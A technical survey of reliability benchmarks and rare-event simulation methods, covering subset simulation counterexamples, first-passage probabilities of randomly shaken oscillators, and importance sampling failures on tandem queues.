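The sum of the 99 squares follows a chi-square distribution with a mean of 99. Failure therefore requires x₁ to exceed a random threshold with a mean of 9.9 − 4.5 = 5.4 and a standard deviation of 1.4. The problem reduces to two independent variables, x₁ and the sum. Its failure probability is 3.77 × 10⁻⁴, while TNO lists 3.79 × 10⁻⁴.

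The function shows that the origin can be misleading in high dimensions. At the origin g equals −4.5, so the most likely combination of inputs is a failure. But random samples lie at a distance of about 10 from the origin, where nearly all of them are safe. The boundary point nearest the origin has x₁ = −4.5 and all other variables equal to zero. FORM approximates the boundary by a plane at that point, which gives a failure probability of Φ(4.5), or 0.999997. If a program ignores the sign and reports Φ(−4.5), its result is about 110 times too low.

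On average, actual failures have x₁ near 2.3, and their other 99 variables lie about 8.2 from the origin instead of the usual 9.9. The failures are spread over all directions of those 99 variables, so a sampling distribution centred on one point covers them badly. Moustapha and colleagues say their importance sampling failed on RP63 because of this spherical shape.

### The six-variable oscillator

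A mass m hangs between two springs with stiffnesses c₁ and c₂, and a constant force F pushes it for a time t. One spring yields at a displacement r, and the system fails if the mass moves further than 3r:

g = 3r − |2F/(mω²) × sin(ωt/2)|, where ω = √((c₁ + c₂)/m)

With c₂ = 0.1, r = 0.5 and all other inputs equal to 1, the mass moves 0.91, which is below the limit of 1.5. The formula gives the largest displacement after the force stops, so there is no need to simulate the motion step by step.

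Moustapha and colleagues call this function the non-linear oscillator and list a failure probability of 3.47 × 10⁻⁷. UQTestFuns' *Test Functions for Reliability Analysis* calls it the undamped oscillator. The failure probability depends heavily on the distribution of F, so the name and formula alone do not define the problem. In the example above, halving the force halves the displacement and makes failure much rarer.

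The reference value also needs an independent check. For most of their problems, Moustapha and colleagues ran plain Monte Carlo until the relative error reached 1%. For the four with the rarest failures, including the oscillator and RP111, they used subset simulation with a very large number of samples. Their value for RP111 is 2.5% below the exact value. No formula is available to check the oscillator's reference value, so it still depends on subset simulation.

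### A jump in the function

RP77 has three normal variables. X₁ has mean 10 and standard deviation 0.5, X₂ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and X₃ has mean 4 and standard deviation 1. The limit-state function is X₁ − X₂ − X₃ if X₃ is at most 5, and X₃ − X₂ otherwise. It jumps by |X₁ − 10| at X₃ = 5.

A search for the design point starts at the means, where X₃ = 4 and the first formula applies. In standard normal coordinates, the plane on which that formula equals zero is at distance 4 from the origin, and its nearest point has X₃ = 6.67. At that point the second formula applies and the system is safe. The second formula then moves the search to X₃ = 2, where the first applies again, so the standard search can alternate between the two points forever. Stopping after one step would give a FORM estimate of Φ(−4) = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. Integrating over X₃ gives 2.69 × 10⁻⁷, nearly 120 times smaller.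 TNO lists 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, which is 7% too high and equals Φ(−5).

The table summarises these functions. Its last row is Breitung's piecewise linear problem, in which the slopes near the origin lead subset simulation to the wrong region.

| Function | Variables | Failure probability | Source of the value | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP31 | 2 | 3.23 × 10⁻³ | integral | strong curvature |
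| Four-branch, with 6/√2 | 2 | 4.46 × 10⁻³ | integral | four regions |
| Hat, inputs with mean 0 | 2 | 1.07 × 10⁻⁴ | integral | boundary that drops steeply far from the design point |
| RP111 | 2 | 8.03 × 10⁻⁷ | integral | four regions, small p |
| RP63 | 100 | 3.77 × 10⁻⁴ | reduction to two variables | many dimensions |
| Six-variable oscillator | 6 | 3.47 × 10⁻⁷ | subset simulation | small p |
| RP77 | 3 | 2.69 × 10⁻⁷ | integral | jump in g |
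| RP110 | 2 | 3.20 × 10⁻⁵ | formula | misleading slopes |

### Breitung's counterexamples

Breitung designed RP110 as one of several counterexamples to subset simulation. They appeared in a 2017 preprint and a 2019 journal version. In all of them, the slopes of g near the origin lead the samples away from the region that contributes most to the failure probability.

In one of these examples, the distribution changes instead of the slope. The variable x₁ is normal, but x₂ has a much heavier upper tail beyond 3.5. Failure occurs when 1.5x₁² + x₂² is at least 52. Near the centre, g falls fastest along x₁, so the samples move towards x₁ = ±5.9. Failures there have a total probability below 10⁻⁸. The heavy tail of x₂ contributes about 2 × 10⁻⁶, but the samples in the early levels give no sign of it.

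A later example shows the mechanism most clearly. Breitung, in *Is it time to adjust the sails?*, takes the smaller of two functions:

g₁ = 0.6 + 0.025(u₁ − u₂)² − 0.1(u₁ + u₂)/√2

g₂ = 5 + (u₁ + u₂)/√2

With s and d defined as before, g₁ is 0.6 + 0.05d² − 0.1s and g₂ is 5 + s, so the system fails if s is at least 6 + 0.5d² or at most −5. The paper gives design points at distances 3.5 and 2.8, but the correct distances for its formulas are 6 and 5. Failure at s ≤ −5 is far more likely, but g₁ determines the early levels because at the origin it is 0.6, while g₂ is 5. The next table gives the probability of falling below each threshold on either side.

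| Threshold for g | Probability on the positive side | Probability on the negative side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.2 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0 | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

At a threshold of 0.4, only about one sample in 6,000 would be on the negative side, so a run with Breitung's 500 samples per level will nearly always have none there. When the threshold reaches 0.1, the negative side is four times as likely as the positive one, but all the Markov chains are on the positive side and their steps are too small to cross the gap. A typical run ends with an estimate near 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, almost 800 times too low.

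Breitung concludes that nobody should rely on subset simulation unless a different kind of method confirms the result. He prefers to search for design points from many starting positions. That would work on his examples, but RP31 and RP63 show that finding the nearest boundary point may still not give the right probability.

### The form in which g is written

FORM's result depends only on the boundary of the failure set, if its search for the design point succeeds. Subset simulation also uses the values of the limit-state function g inside the safe region, so its result can change when someone rewrites g without changing the failure set.

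Breitung illustrates this with a system that fails if u₁ exceeds 5 or u₂ falls below −4. With g as the smaller of 5 − u₁ and 4 + u₂, subset simulation correctly gives about Φ(−4). He then replaces the second term with a logistic curve that crosses zero at the same place, and reports an estimate of Φ(−5), which is 110 times too low. But the formula in the preprint does not seem to give this result. At the origin, the logistic term is about 0.5 and the linear term is 5, so the logistic term determines g almost everywhere and should lead the samples towards u₂ = −4. He may have used a different scale in the computation.

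A change of scale alone is enough to make the method fail. Multiplying 4 + u₂ by 10 leaves the failure set unchanged, but u₁ then determines the early levels. The first threshold, set so that 10% of samples fall below it, is about 3.7. A sample can fall below it with u₁ above 1.28 or u₂ below −3.63, but only about one sample in 7,000 meets the second condition. With 500 samples, about 93% of runs will have none that meet it, although the u₂ direction accounts for 99% of the failure probability.

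Yang, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness of Subset Simulation to Functional Forms of Limit State Functions*, studied this dependence systematically for systems with several components. They found that normalising the component functions removes the effect of scale, but does not help when a component has a nonlinear form such as an exponential. They proposed a generalised algorithm that handles changes in functional form that preserve the components' failure sets and monotonicity. This fixes the method for systems whose components are known, but is less useful when a program returns a single value of g and the user does not know which components produced it.

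### Keeping samples in every direction

*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* addresses the counterexamples more directly. The method divides the space into bins, each covering a range of directions from the origin. Every bin has its own threshold at each level, so samples in a direction where g falls slowly are not ranked against samples in a direction where it falls fast. A bin stops when its threshold reaches zero, and the final estimate is the sum over the bins. The algorithm ends when the bins still in progress could add no more than 0.1% to that sum.

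The paper compares this method with standard subset simulation on RP110, running each 10,000 times. It measures accuracy by the root-mean-square error of the estimate's base-10 logarithm, which is converted to a typical factor of error in the table.

| Samples per level | Standard method | Two bins that separate the failure regions | Two bins that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78 | 3.2 | 76 |
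| 4,000 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 5.6 |

The improvement is large when the bins suit the problem, and it requires only 6% more evaluations of g at 500 samples per level. The unsuitable bins divide the plane into left and right halves, so the main region shares a bin with half of the minor one and the original difficulty returns.

In these runs, the standard method with 500 samples per level gives an average estimate of 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, within 1% of the exact value. This contradicts part of Breitung's criticism, that the estimates are systematically biased. Most of the estimates are far too low, but a few very high ones raise the average.

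Breitung expected that with several equally likely failure regions, the average estimate would remain too low even over many runs. The paper tests this on a problem related to RP111 with a threshold of 12, whose exact failure probability is 1.35 × 10⁻⁶. The standard method's average is slightly too high, at 1.52 × 10⁻⁶ with 500 samples per level and 1.38 × 10⁻⁶ with 4,000. Subset simulation multiplies the fractions of samples that pass each level, and by symmetry these fractions are the same in all four regions. A run that loses a region can therefore still estimate the total correctly, even though it misrepresents how the system fails. The directional method is slightly less accurate than the standard one here because it must estimate a separate threshold for each bin from the same number of samples.

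The choice of bins remains the main weakness. The paper notes that engineers often have some idea of how their system can fail and can choose bins accordingly. Without that knowledge, the obvious choice is one bin for each combination of the variables' signs, which means four bins for two variables but about 10³⁰ for the hundred variables of RP63. The paper suggests that a future version of the method could create bins as it runs, based on clusters in the samples. It leaves comparisons with other fixes to future work, including the niching variant of subset simulation, whose journal version appeared in 2025.

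## Oscillators under random shaking

The force on the six-variable oscillator in the previous section is constant, but wind and earthquakes push a structure with a force that changes randomly from moment to moment. Engineers call finding the probability that the motion crosses a threshold at any time during the shaking the first-passage problem.

### From shaking to normal variables

The simplest case is a mass on a damped spring, whose displacement x follows

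ẍ + 2ζωẋ + ω²x = w(t)

Here ω is the natural frequency, ζ is the damping ratio, and w is white noise, a random force per unit mass whose values at different moments are independent. The mass starts at rest, and the system fails if |x| reaches a threshold b during a fixed interval. The running example has a natural period of one second, 5% damping and 30 seconds of shaking.

A simulation divides the 30 seconds into 1,500 steps of 0.02 seconds and holds the force constant during each step. Each force is an independent standard normal variable ξ multiplied by a constant, so 1,500 normal variables determine the path. The limit-state function is b minus the largest |x| over all steps.

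The time step is part of the problem's definition, because a path can cross the threshold b and return between two steps. If b is five standard deviations of the motion, checking every 0.02 seconds lowers the failure probability by about 2%, and checking every 0.05 seconds lowers it by about 9%. A reference value computed with one step is therefore slightly wrong for a method that uses another.

### One pair of half-spaces per time step

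Because the equation is linear, the displacement at step k is a weighted sum of the noise up to that step:

xₖ = rₖ₁ξ₁ + rₖ₂ξ₂ + … + rₖₖξₖ

The weight rₖⱼ is the displacement at step k that one unit of noise at step j causes. A single computed vibration after one short push supplies all the weights. The displacement xₖ is normal with mean zero, and its variance σₖ² is the sum of the squared weights. The paths with |xₖ| ≥ b fill two half-spaces on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance b/σₖ. The probability of failing at step k is therefore exactly

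Pₖ = 2Φ(−b/σₖ)

In the example, σₖ grows from zero and levels off after about five seconds. If b is five times the final value of σₖ, then Pₖ = 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ at each later step.

The system fails if it fails at any step, so the failure set is the union of all these half-spaces. They overlap heavily because a mass beyond the threshold at one step is usually still beyond it at the next. The sum Z of all the Pₖ is 7.1 × 10⁻⁴, which is only an upper bound on the failure probability.

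*Rare Event Simulation* (2015) notes that the first-passage problem has no analytical solution even for a single linear oscillator. FORM with one design point approximates the failure region by a single half-space and gives a failure probability of Φ(−5) = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, about 500 times too low.

A classical approximation uses Rice's formula, which gives the expected rate of threshold crossings for this oscillator as 2 exp(−12.5), or 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ per second. Treating the crossings as independent and allowing for the start from rest gives a failure probability of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. Kanjilal, Papaioannou and Straub (2020), in *Cross entropy-based importance sampling for first-passage probability estimation*, point out that crossings in real responses are often not independent. The vibration fades slowly, so a mass that swings past b may well pass −b half a second later. Correcting for such clusters lowers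 the estimate by about a fifth, to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, but the correction is also approximate.

### Au and Beck's estimator

*First Excursion Probabilities for Linear Systems by Very Efficient Importance Sampling* (Au and Beck, 2001) uses the half-spaces to build a sampling distribution under which every path fails. The method has four steps.

1. Choose a time step k with probability Pₖ/Z.
2. Draw a path that fails at step k. To do so, draw all the normal variables as usual, then replace their component in the direction of the weights rₖ with a normal value beyond b/σₖ, and give it a random sign.
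3. Count the steps at which this path is beyond the threshold, and call the number M.
4. Repeat for N paths, average 1/M and multiply by Z.

The density of a path drawn in this way is a mixture over the time steps. If f is the original density, then f/Pₖ is the density of paths that fail at step k, and the mixture is

q = Σ (Pₖ/Z) × (f/Pₖ) = f × M/Z

where the sum includes only the M steps at which the path fails. The Pₖ cancel, and the likelihood ratio f/q is Z/M. Put differently, the sampler can reach a path with M failing steps in M ways, and dividing by M corrects for this.

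No weight can exceed Z, so the relative variance of one sample is at most Z/p − 1, where p is the failure probability. This bound is about 3.8 in the example, so 380 paths are enough for a relative error of 10%. In practice the estimator needs closer to 60, because M varies little between failing paths. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 670,000. The estimator covers every possible moment of failure by construction, so it cannot miss a region as the sampler in the two-region problem did.

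If the threshold rises while the time steps stay the same, failing paths spend less time beyond it and M approaches 1. The relative error then falls towards zero, which is a stronger property than bounded relative error. *Importance sampling the union of rare events* uses the same construction for general unions, but its error bound of √((J − 1)/N) is very loose here. With J = 1,500 time steps, the bound would require 150,000 paths.

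The method extends directly to buildings in which any of several storeys may fail. *Surface decomposition method for sensitivity analysis of first-passage dynamic reliability* (2025) writes the estimator as a sum over all responses and time steps, and M is then the number of combinations of response and time step that fail.

### Where the reference values come from

For linear oscillators, a long run of Au and Beck's estimator can supply a reference failure probability with a reliable error bar, although the value is still a simulation result. In the example, about 6,000 paths give a relative error of 1%. Comparing the estimator with plain Monte Carlo at a lower threshold can reveal mistakes in the weights rₖ. At four standard deviations, the failure probability is about 1%, and an ordinary computer can estimate it by plain Monte Carlo with a relative error of 1% in less than a minute.

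Another independent check is to solve the Kolmogorov equation, which describes how the joint probability density of displacement and velocity changes over time. This is feasible for one oscillator, which has only those two variables. Kanjilal and colleagues note that the equation is hard to solve in many dimensions, which limits this check to small structures.

Nonlinear oscillators are much harder to solve. In a Duffing oscillator, the spring's force contains a cubic term, x + εx³ instead of x. In a hysteretic oscillator, the force depends on the past motion as well as the current displacement, as in a steel frame that has yielded. The displacement is then no longer a weighted sum of the noise, so the failure regions are no longer half-spaces with exact probabilities. Bucher and Macke (2002) write in *Time-variant reliability* that exact solutions exist for some nonlinear systems, but only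 for the steady-state probability density of the motion. They know of none for first passage.

For the Duffing oscillator under white noise, the steady-state density still gives the exact long-run rate of threshold crossings. If the spring's restoring force at the threshold b is 25% greater than a linear spring's, the crossing rate is only about a fifth of the linear rate, so linear reference values do not apply even for this mild nonlinearity. But the failure probability also depends on how the crossings cluster, which the rate does not show.

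Reference values for nonlinear oscillators therefore come from long simulations. With 1,500 steps per path, a program that computes 10⁸ steps per second takes 25 minutes to estimate a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ with a relative error of 1%. The same accuracy takes 17 days at 10⁻⁷.

### Why sampling around a design point breaks down

A common form of importance sampling draws from a normal distribution centred on the design point. A large number of variables does not by itself rule this out. For a single half-space, the sampler shifts the mean in only one direction, so the other 1,499 variables have no effect on the weights. Au and Beck (2002), in *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions*, found that design-point densities remain applicable as long as their covariance matrix stays close to the identity, so that the sampler keeps close to the original spread in every direction.

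The condition is strict because small errors multiply. If the sampler uses a standard deviation s instead of 1, each variable that does not affect failure multiplies the second moment of the estimator by s²/√(2s² − 1). This factor is 1.015 for s = 1.1 and 1.029 for s = 0.9, and the table shows its effect over many variables.

| Variables | Second moment if the spread is 10% too wide | Second moment if the spread is 10% too narrow |
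|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 times larger | 1.3 times larger |
| 100 | 4.6 times larger | 17 times larger |
| 1,500 | 9 × 10⁹ times larger | 3 × 10¹⁸ times larger |

If s² is 0.5 or less, even one such variable makes the second moment infinite. Methods that estimate the spread from samples inevitably make small errors in it, and with 1,500 variables these errors are enough to make the methods fail.

Au and Beck also found that samplers centred on randomly generated failure points generally don't work in high dimensions. In the example, the design point lies 5 from the origin, but random paths, including those that fail, lie about 38.7 (√1,500) away. Adding ordinary noise to a failure point at that distance produces points about 55 from the origin. The original density there is practically zero, so a typical likelihood ratio is about exp(−750), which rounds to zero in double precision.

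Strong nonlinearity causes a different problem. The design point may be far from most failures, as in RP63. In *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008) conclude that choosing a suitable fixed sampling density is practically impossible for general problems of this kind. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) describes their concept of an "Important Ring", the thin shell around the origin that contains nearly all random samples. The failure probability depends mainly on which parts of this shell correspond to failure, and the design point lies far inside the shell.

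High dimension also affects the Markov chains in subset simulation. The standard Metropolis–Hastings rule proposes a change to all variables at once and accepts or rejects it as a whole. With 1,500 variables and steps of standard deviation 1, it would accept fewer than one proposal in 10⁷⁰. Au and Beck's modified rule accepts or rejects the change to each variable separately, and accepts about 70% of them. It then checks once whether the complete path is still inside the current level. Katafygiotis and Zuev explain geometrically why this works.

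### The Innsbruck benchmark

In 2004 researchers at the University of Innsbruck proposed a joint test to compare the accuracy and computing effort of methods for problems with many variables. *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions* (2004) had shown that procedures that work well in low dimensions may become impractical in high ones, though some forms of Monte Carlo remain practical. *Benchmark Study on Reliability Estimation in Higher Dimensions of Structural Systems* (2005) describes the test's three problems, which cover linear and nonlinear systems with uncertain materials, uncertain loads or both. Schuëller and Pradlwarter published an overview of the study in *Benchmark study on reliability estimation in higher dimensions of structural systems* (2007).

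In *Application of subset simulation methods to reliability benchmark problems*, Au, Ching and Beck (2006) applied three variants of subset simulation to the benchmark. The original variant uses Markov chains and could treat all three problems. The second splits trajectories by keeping the shaking until a path reaches an intermediate threshold and drawing new shaking afterwards. Later shaking cannot change earlier motion, so every new path also reaches that threshold and the algorithm rejects none. The structure's properties must be fixed, because a new stiffness would change the motion from the start. The third variant combines splitting with Markov chains and can also treat structures with uncertain properties. In the conference version, Au and colleagues report that the two newer variants save some computation on the first-passage problems.

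Katafygiotis and Cheung (2007), in *Application of spherical subset simulation method and auxiliary domain method*, entered two methods. Spherical subset simulation divides the failure set into subregions, estimates the probability of each as a product of larger factors, and adds the results. The auxiliary domain method explores the failure set with Markov chains and approximates it by a union of half-spaces. It samples directly from this union, then uses a modified subset simulation to move from the union to the true failure set. If the approximation is good, this can take fewer levels than starting from ordinary random paths. The true failure set may be nonlinear, but the structure's properties must be fixed.

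The organisers' group entered line sampling (Pradlwarter, Schuëller and colleagues, 2007, *Application of line sampling simulation method to reliability benchmark problems*). The method draws random lines parallel to a chosen direction and finds where each one enters the failure set. If a line enters at distance c and stays inside, it contributes Φ(−c), and the estimate is the average over all lines. If the failure set is a half-space and the chosen direction is perpendicular to its boundary, one line gives the exact answer. The linear oscillator is harder because the best direction for a failure after 10 seconds is nearly perpendicular to the best one for a failure after 20 seconds.

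The benchmark gave these groups a common set of problems, but each group applied its own method, and both subset simulation papers describe their methods as effective or efficient. The organisers also had a stake in the outcome, since FWF, the Austrian Science Fund, describes the benchmark as the culmination of the project that introduced line sampling. The results may still be correct, but the entrants' own assessments are weak grounds for ranking the methods.

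In the running example, subset simulation would need about 13,000 paths for a relative error of 10%, even if all its samples were independent, compared with about 60 for Au and Beck's estimator. But unlike that estimator, subset simulation works just as well when the spring is nonlinear.

### Uncertain stiffness and damping

Engineers rarely know a structure's stiffness and damping exactly. For any fixed values of these parameters, the response is still linear in the noise, so Au and Beck's estimator gives the failure probability conditional on those values. The overall failure probability is the average of these conditional probabilities over the distribution of the parameters.

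The average is difficult to estimate because the conditional probability varies so much. In the example, reducing the damping from 5% to 4% raises the crossing rate 12-fold, and increasing it to 6% lowers the rate by the same factor. If 4% and 6% were equally likely, the structures with 4% damping would account for more than 99% of the expected crossings. Sampling typical parameters therefore wastes most of the effort.

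Earlier methods looked for a design point among the parameters and sampled around it, which works if there is a single important region that is easy to find. Kanjilal and colleagues instead fit the sampling distribution in several rounds with the cross-entropy method. Each round samples some parameters, computes or approximates their conditional failure probabilities, and moves the distribution closer to the ideal one, whose density is proportional to the parameters' original density times their conditional failure probability. The final stage draws parameters from the fitted distribution and failing paths from Au and Beck's distribution. The method requires no prior analysis of the structure, but the structure must be linear. *Series system reliability of uncertain linear structures under Gaussian excitation* (Kanjilal, Papaioannou and Straub, 2021) later extended the approach to structures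 with several first-passage failure events.

Line sampling has also improved since the benchmark. Valdebenito, Wei and colleagues developed a multidomain version in *Failure probability estimation of a class of series systems* for systems whose components respond linearly to normal variables. The linear oscillator is one such system, with one component per time step. *Efficient Estimation of Reliability of Uncertain Linear Structural Systems* (Tatarevic, 2024) compared multidomain line sampling with Au and Beck's estimator on a single oscillator and a ten-storey frame, both with random parameters. Multidomain line sampling did better on both, so Au and Beck's estimator is no longer necessarily the best choice, even for linear structures.

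Other researchers have relaxed the assumption of normal loads. The force of wind depends on the square of its speed, so normally distributed gusts produce a force that is not normal. *First-passage reliability sensitivity analysis of linear systems subjected to non-Gaussian wind excitations* (2026) therefore uses a quadratic limit-state function for each time step and calculates the probabilities by line sampling, since the half-space formula no longer applies. In *Development of a Method for Assessing the Reliability of Machines*, Besedin (2024) handles loads with the heavier-tailed Student's t distribution by building the sampler from a normal approximation, and checks the results with plain Monte Carlo.

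## A queueing network on which the standard importance sampling method fails

Au and Beck's estimator for linear oscillators is reliable because its sampling distribution covers every moment at which the motion can cross the threshold. In queueing problems, the standard form of importance sampling is instead designed around the single most likely way for the system to overflow. This works for one queue but can fail for two queues in series (a tandem queue). This small problem has been a benchmark for new methods since about 1990.

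### The tandem queue and its exact answers

Customers arrive at random at rate λ and queue for a server that works at rate μ₁. They then queue for a second server, which works at rate μ₂, and leave after being served. All times between events are exponentially distributed, so the system's future depends only on the numbers of customers i and j in the two queues. Both service rates exceed the arrival rate. The failure probability p is the probability that a system starting with one customer in the first queue reaches a total of n customers before it empties. Dupuis, Sezer and Wang (2007) note in *Dynamic Importance Sampling for Queueing Networks* that exchanging the two service rates or multiplying all three rates by the same number leaves p unchanged. The rates below therefore sum to 1, with μ₂ ≤ μ₁.

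Let h(i, j) be the probability of overflow from the state (i, j). Looking one event ahead gives one linear equation per state, as for the single queue. With λ = 0.1 and μ₁ = μ₂ = 0.45, the rates are in the proportion 2 : 9 : 9, and for n = 3 the equations are

h(1,0) = [2h(2,0) + 9h(0,1)]/11

h(0,1) = 2h(1,1)/11

h(2,0) = [2 + 9h(1,1)]/11

h(1,1) = [2 + 9h(0,2) + 9h(1,0)]/20

h(0,2) = [2 + 9h(0,1)]/11

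The denominator is 11 when one server is idle and 20 when both are busy. Substitution gives h(1,1) = 0.246 and p = h(1,0) = 0.106. A computer immediately solves the 209 equations for n = 20 and the 1,274 for n = 50. Dupuis and colleagues report p = 6.0 × 10⁻¹² for n = 20 and 3.80 × 10⁻³¹ for n = 50.

The long-run distribution of customers provides a separate check on the exact values. The long-run probability of finding i and j customers is proportional to ρ₁ⁱρ₂ʲ, where ρ₁ = λ/μ₁ and ρ₂ = λ/μ₂. Between one empty period and the next, the total therefore climbs from n − 1 to n an average of Σρ₁ⁱρ₂ʲ times, summed over all i and j with i + j = n − 1. This average is at least p. If both ratios equal ρ, it is nρⁿ⁻¹, or 7.8 × 10⁻¹² for n = 20. It exceeds p because a system that reaches n can drop below n and climb back before emptying, which happens each time with a probability of about ρ. Multiplying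 by 1 − ρ corrects for this and gives 6.04 × 10⁻¹² for n = 20 and 3.82 × 10⁻³¹ for n = 50, within 1% of the exact values.

### Swapping two rates

In 1989 Parekh and Walrand proposed simulating such a network with the arrival rate and the smallest service rate swapped. In the example, arrivals then have rate 0.45 and the second server has rate 0.1, so customers accumulate and overflow becomes common.

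Their argument comes from large deviations theory, which studies how the probabilities of rare events decay. A random stream of events with rate a can behave for one unit of time as if its rate were a′. The probability of this is roughly exp(−c), where

c = a′ log(a′/a) − a′ + a

Suppose arrivals behave as if their rate were λ′ and a server with rate μ behaves as if its rate were μ′. The queue then grows by λ′ − μ′ customers per unit of time. Adding the two values of c and dividing by λ′ − μ′ gives the exponent per additional customer. This exponent is smallest at λ′ = μ and μ′ = λ, where it equals log(μ/λ). Since log(μ/λ) is smaller for a slower server, the most likely overflow looks like a system in which the arrival rate and the slower server's rate are swapped. The overflow probability decays roughly as (λ/μ₂)ⁿ.

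For a single queue, the swap is asymptotically efficient under mild conditions. But in *Importance sampling for Markovian tandem queues using subsolutions*, Buijsrogge, de Boer and Scheinhardt (2021) write that Parekh and Walrand themselves noticed that it performed poorly in some networks.

### What an empty second queue does to the weights

Along a simulated path, each arrival multiplies the likelihood ratio by λ/μ₂, because arrivals are less likely under the original rates, and each departure from the second queue multiplies it by μ₂/λ. A path that starts with one customer and ends with n has n − 1 more arrivals than departures, so the product of these factors is (λ/μ₂)ⁿ⁻¹. If the likelihood ratio had no other factors, it would be the same for every overflowing path and the method would work very well.

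The other contribution comes from the time between events. A stretch of time without an arrival is more likely under the original rates, since arrivals are then slower. A stretch in which the second server is busy but finishes nobody is less likely, since the original server is faster. While the second server is busy, these two effects cancel exactly. When it is idle, only the effect of the arrivals remains, and the weight grows by a factor of exp(μ₂ − λ) per unit of time. A simulation that records only the order of events has a similar factor. If K is the number of events that occur while the second queue is empty, then

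weight = (λ/μ₂)ⁿ⁻¹ × [(μ₁ + μ₂)/(μ₁ + λ)]ᴷ

In the example, the factor in square brackets is 18/11, or about 1.64, so twenty events that occur while the second queue is empty multiply the weight by about 19,000.

A single queue has no such factor, because the run ends when the queue empties. In the tandem queue, the second queue can stay empty for a long time while customers accumulate in the first.

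### Where the swap is efficient

Glasserman and Kou proved in 1995 that the swap is asymptotically efficient for some rates but not for all. One of their necessary conditions for efficiency is that μ₂ not exceed √2 − 1, or about 0.414. According to Dupuis and colleagues, the swap can fail when the two service rates are nearly equal and the arrival rate is small.

That number depends on how the program treats an idle server. In many analyses, an idle server keeps producing fictitious service completions, which leave the queues unchanged but keep the total event rate at 1. Each fictitious completion at the second server multiplies the weight by μ₂/λ. A run of k of them has original probability μ₂ᵏ, so it contributes a term proportional to (μ₂²/λ)ᵏ to the second moment. If μ₂² is at least λ, the sum over k is infinite, and so is the variance. When the second server is the slower one, λ is at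 most 1 − 2μ₂, so finite variance requires μ₂² < 1 − 2μ₂, or equivalently μ₂ < √2 − 1.

Buijsrogge, de Boer and Scheinhardt (2020), in *On State-Independent Importance Sampling for the GI|GI|1 Tandem Queue*, derive another necessary condition for simulations that draw the actual arrival and service times. They consider the unlikely path on which the first server completes no services before the overflow, so the second server stays idle. This path's contribution to the second moment is small enough for efficiency only if 2μ₂ ≤ 2λ + μ₁. The table expresses both conditions as ratios, and the method cannot be efficient where either ratio exceeds 1.

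| λ, μ₁, μ₂ | With fictitious services: μ₂²/λ | With actual times: 2μ₂/(2λ + μ₁) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 | 2.03 | 1.38 |
| 0.10, 0.50, 0.40 | 1.60 | 1.14 |
| 0.05, 0.65, 0.30 | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Neither condition guarantees efficiency when the ratio is below 1. The third row shows that one program can have finite variance and another infinite variance, even when both simulate the same queue with the same swapped rates.

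In 2006 de Boer extended Glasserman and Kou's conditions and showed that the estimator's variance can be infinite. He also proved that for two queues with exponential times, no fixed set of changed rates other than the swap can be asymptotically efficient. His numerical computations showed that the order of the servers affects the estimator's efficiency, even though it does not affect p.

Researchers can study such questions without simulation, because the estimator's second moment solves the same linear equations as the failure probability, with each original transition probability P replaced by P²/Q, where Q is the transition probability used in importance sampling. The tandem queue therefore has reference values for both the failure probability and a method's variance, which few of the structural test functions have.

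### A small error bar on an estimate that is too low

With equal service rates and the example's swapped rates, the next event when the second queue is empty is an arrival with probability 1/2. Otherwise a customer moves to the second queue, which later empties again with probability 2/9, provided the first queue does not empty. K therefore increases at least once more with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/9 = 11/18. Each increase multiplies the weight by 18/11, which cancels this probability, so every value of K contributes equally to the average.

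The contributions stop only when the total reaches n. When the service rates are equal, the customers in an overflowing system are about equally likely to be split between the queues in any proportion. Each customer who accumulates in the first queue corresponds to about 1.2 events with the second queue empty. For n = 50, all values of K up to about 60 therefore matter, but a simulated path reaches K = 60 with probability 2 × 10⁻¹³.

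In 20,000 runs, the largest K is typically about 21. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the simulation's estimate would be about 60% too low, with a reported relative error of 10% to 15%. As in Breitung's two-region problem, the reported error is small because the runs contain none of the paths with very large weights. Ten times as many runs would raise the largest K by only about five.

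Someone who checked the program only at values of n small enough for plain Monte Carlo would not notice the flaw. For n = 20, the relevant values of K extend to about 24, so 20,000 runs reach most of them and the estimate is usually not far off.

The error can be much smaller when the service rates are unequal. For λ = 0.1, μ₁ = 0.5 and μ₂ = 0.4, the chance of a further increase in K is 5/9 and the weight grows by a factor of 1.5, so each value of K contributes a sixth less to p than the one before. By the same rough calculation, 20,000 runs miss about 4% of p, however large n is. But the variance divided by p² still grows exponentially with n, because the squared weight grows by a factor of 2.25 with each increase in K, and each value of K therefore contributes a quarter more to the second moment than the one before. The method fails the test of asymptotic efficiency for both sets of rates,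 but a typical user would get a badly wrong answer only with the equal service rates.

### A less likely way for the event to happen

In 1997 Glasserman and Wang published counterexamples outside queueing networks. *On asymptotically efficient simulation of large deviation probabilities* describes them as variations on two textbook problems, a random walk crossing a level and an average far from its mean. In both, the sampling distribution that large deviations theory suggests can be inefficient, and the relative error can grow without bound.

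An average of m independent standard normal variables shows the mechanism. Suppose failure means an average of at least a or at most −b, with b larger than a. The upper region is more likely, so the standard method shifts the mean of each variable to a. The probability p then decays roughly as exp(−ma²/2), and an efficient estimator needs a second moment that decays as exp(−ma²). But the rare samples that land in the lower region have enormous weights and contribute about

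exp(m[a² − (b − a)²/2])

This contribution is small enough only if b is at least 3a. If b is below about 2.4a, it grows with m, so the variance tends to infinity while the failure probability tends to zero. The earlier example of a normal variable that fails above 4 or below −8 is the case m = 64, a = 0.5 and b = 1.

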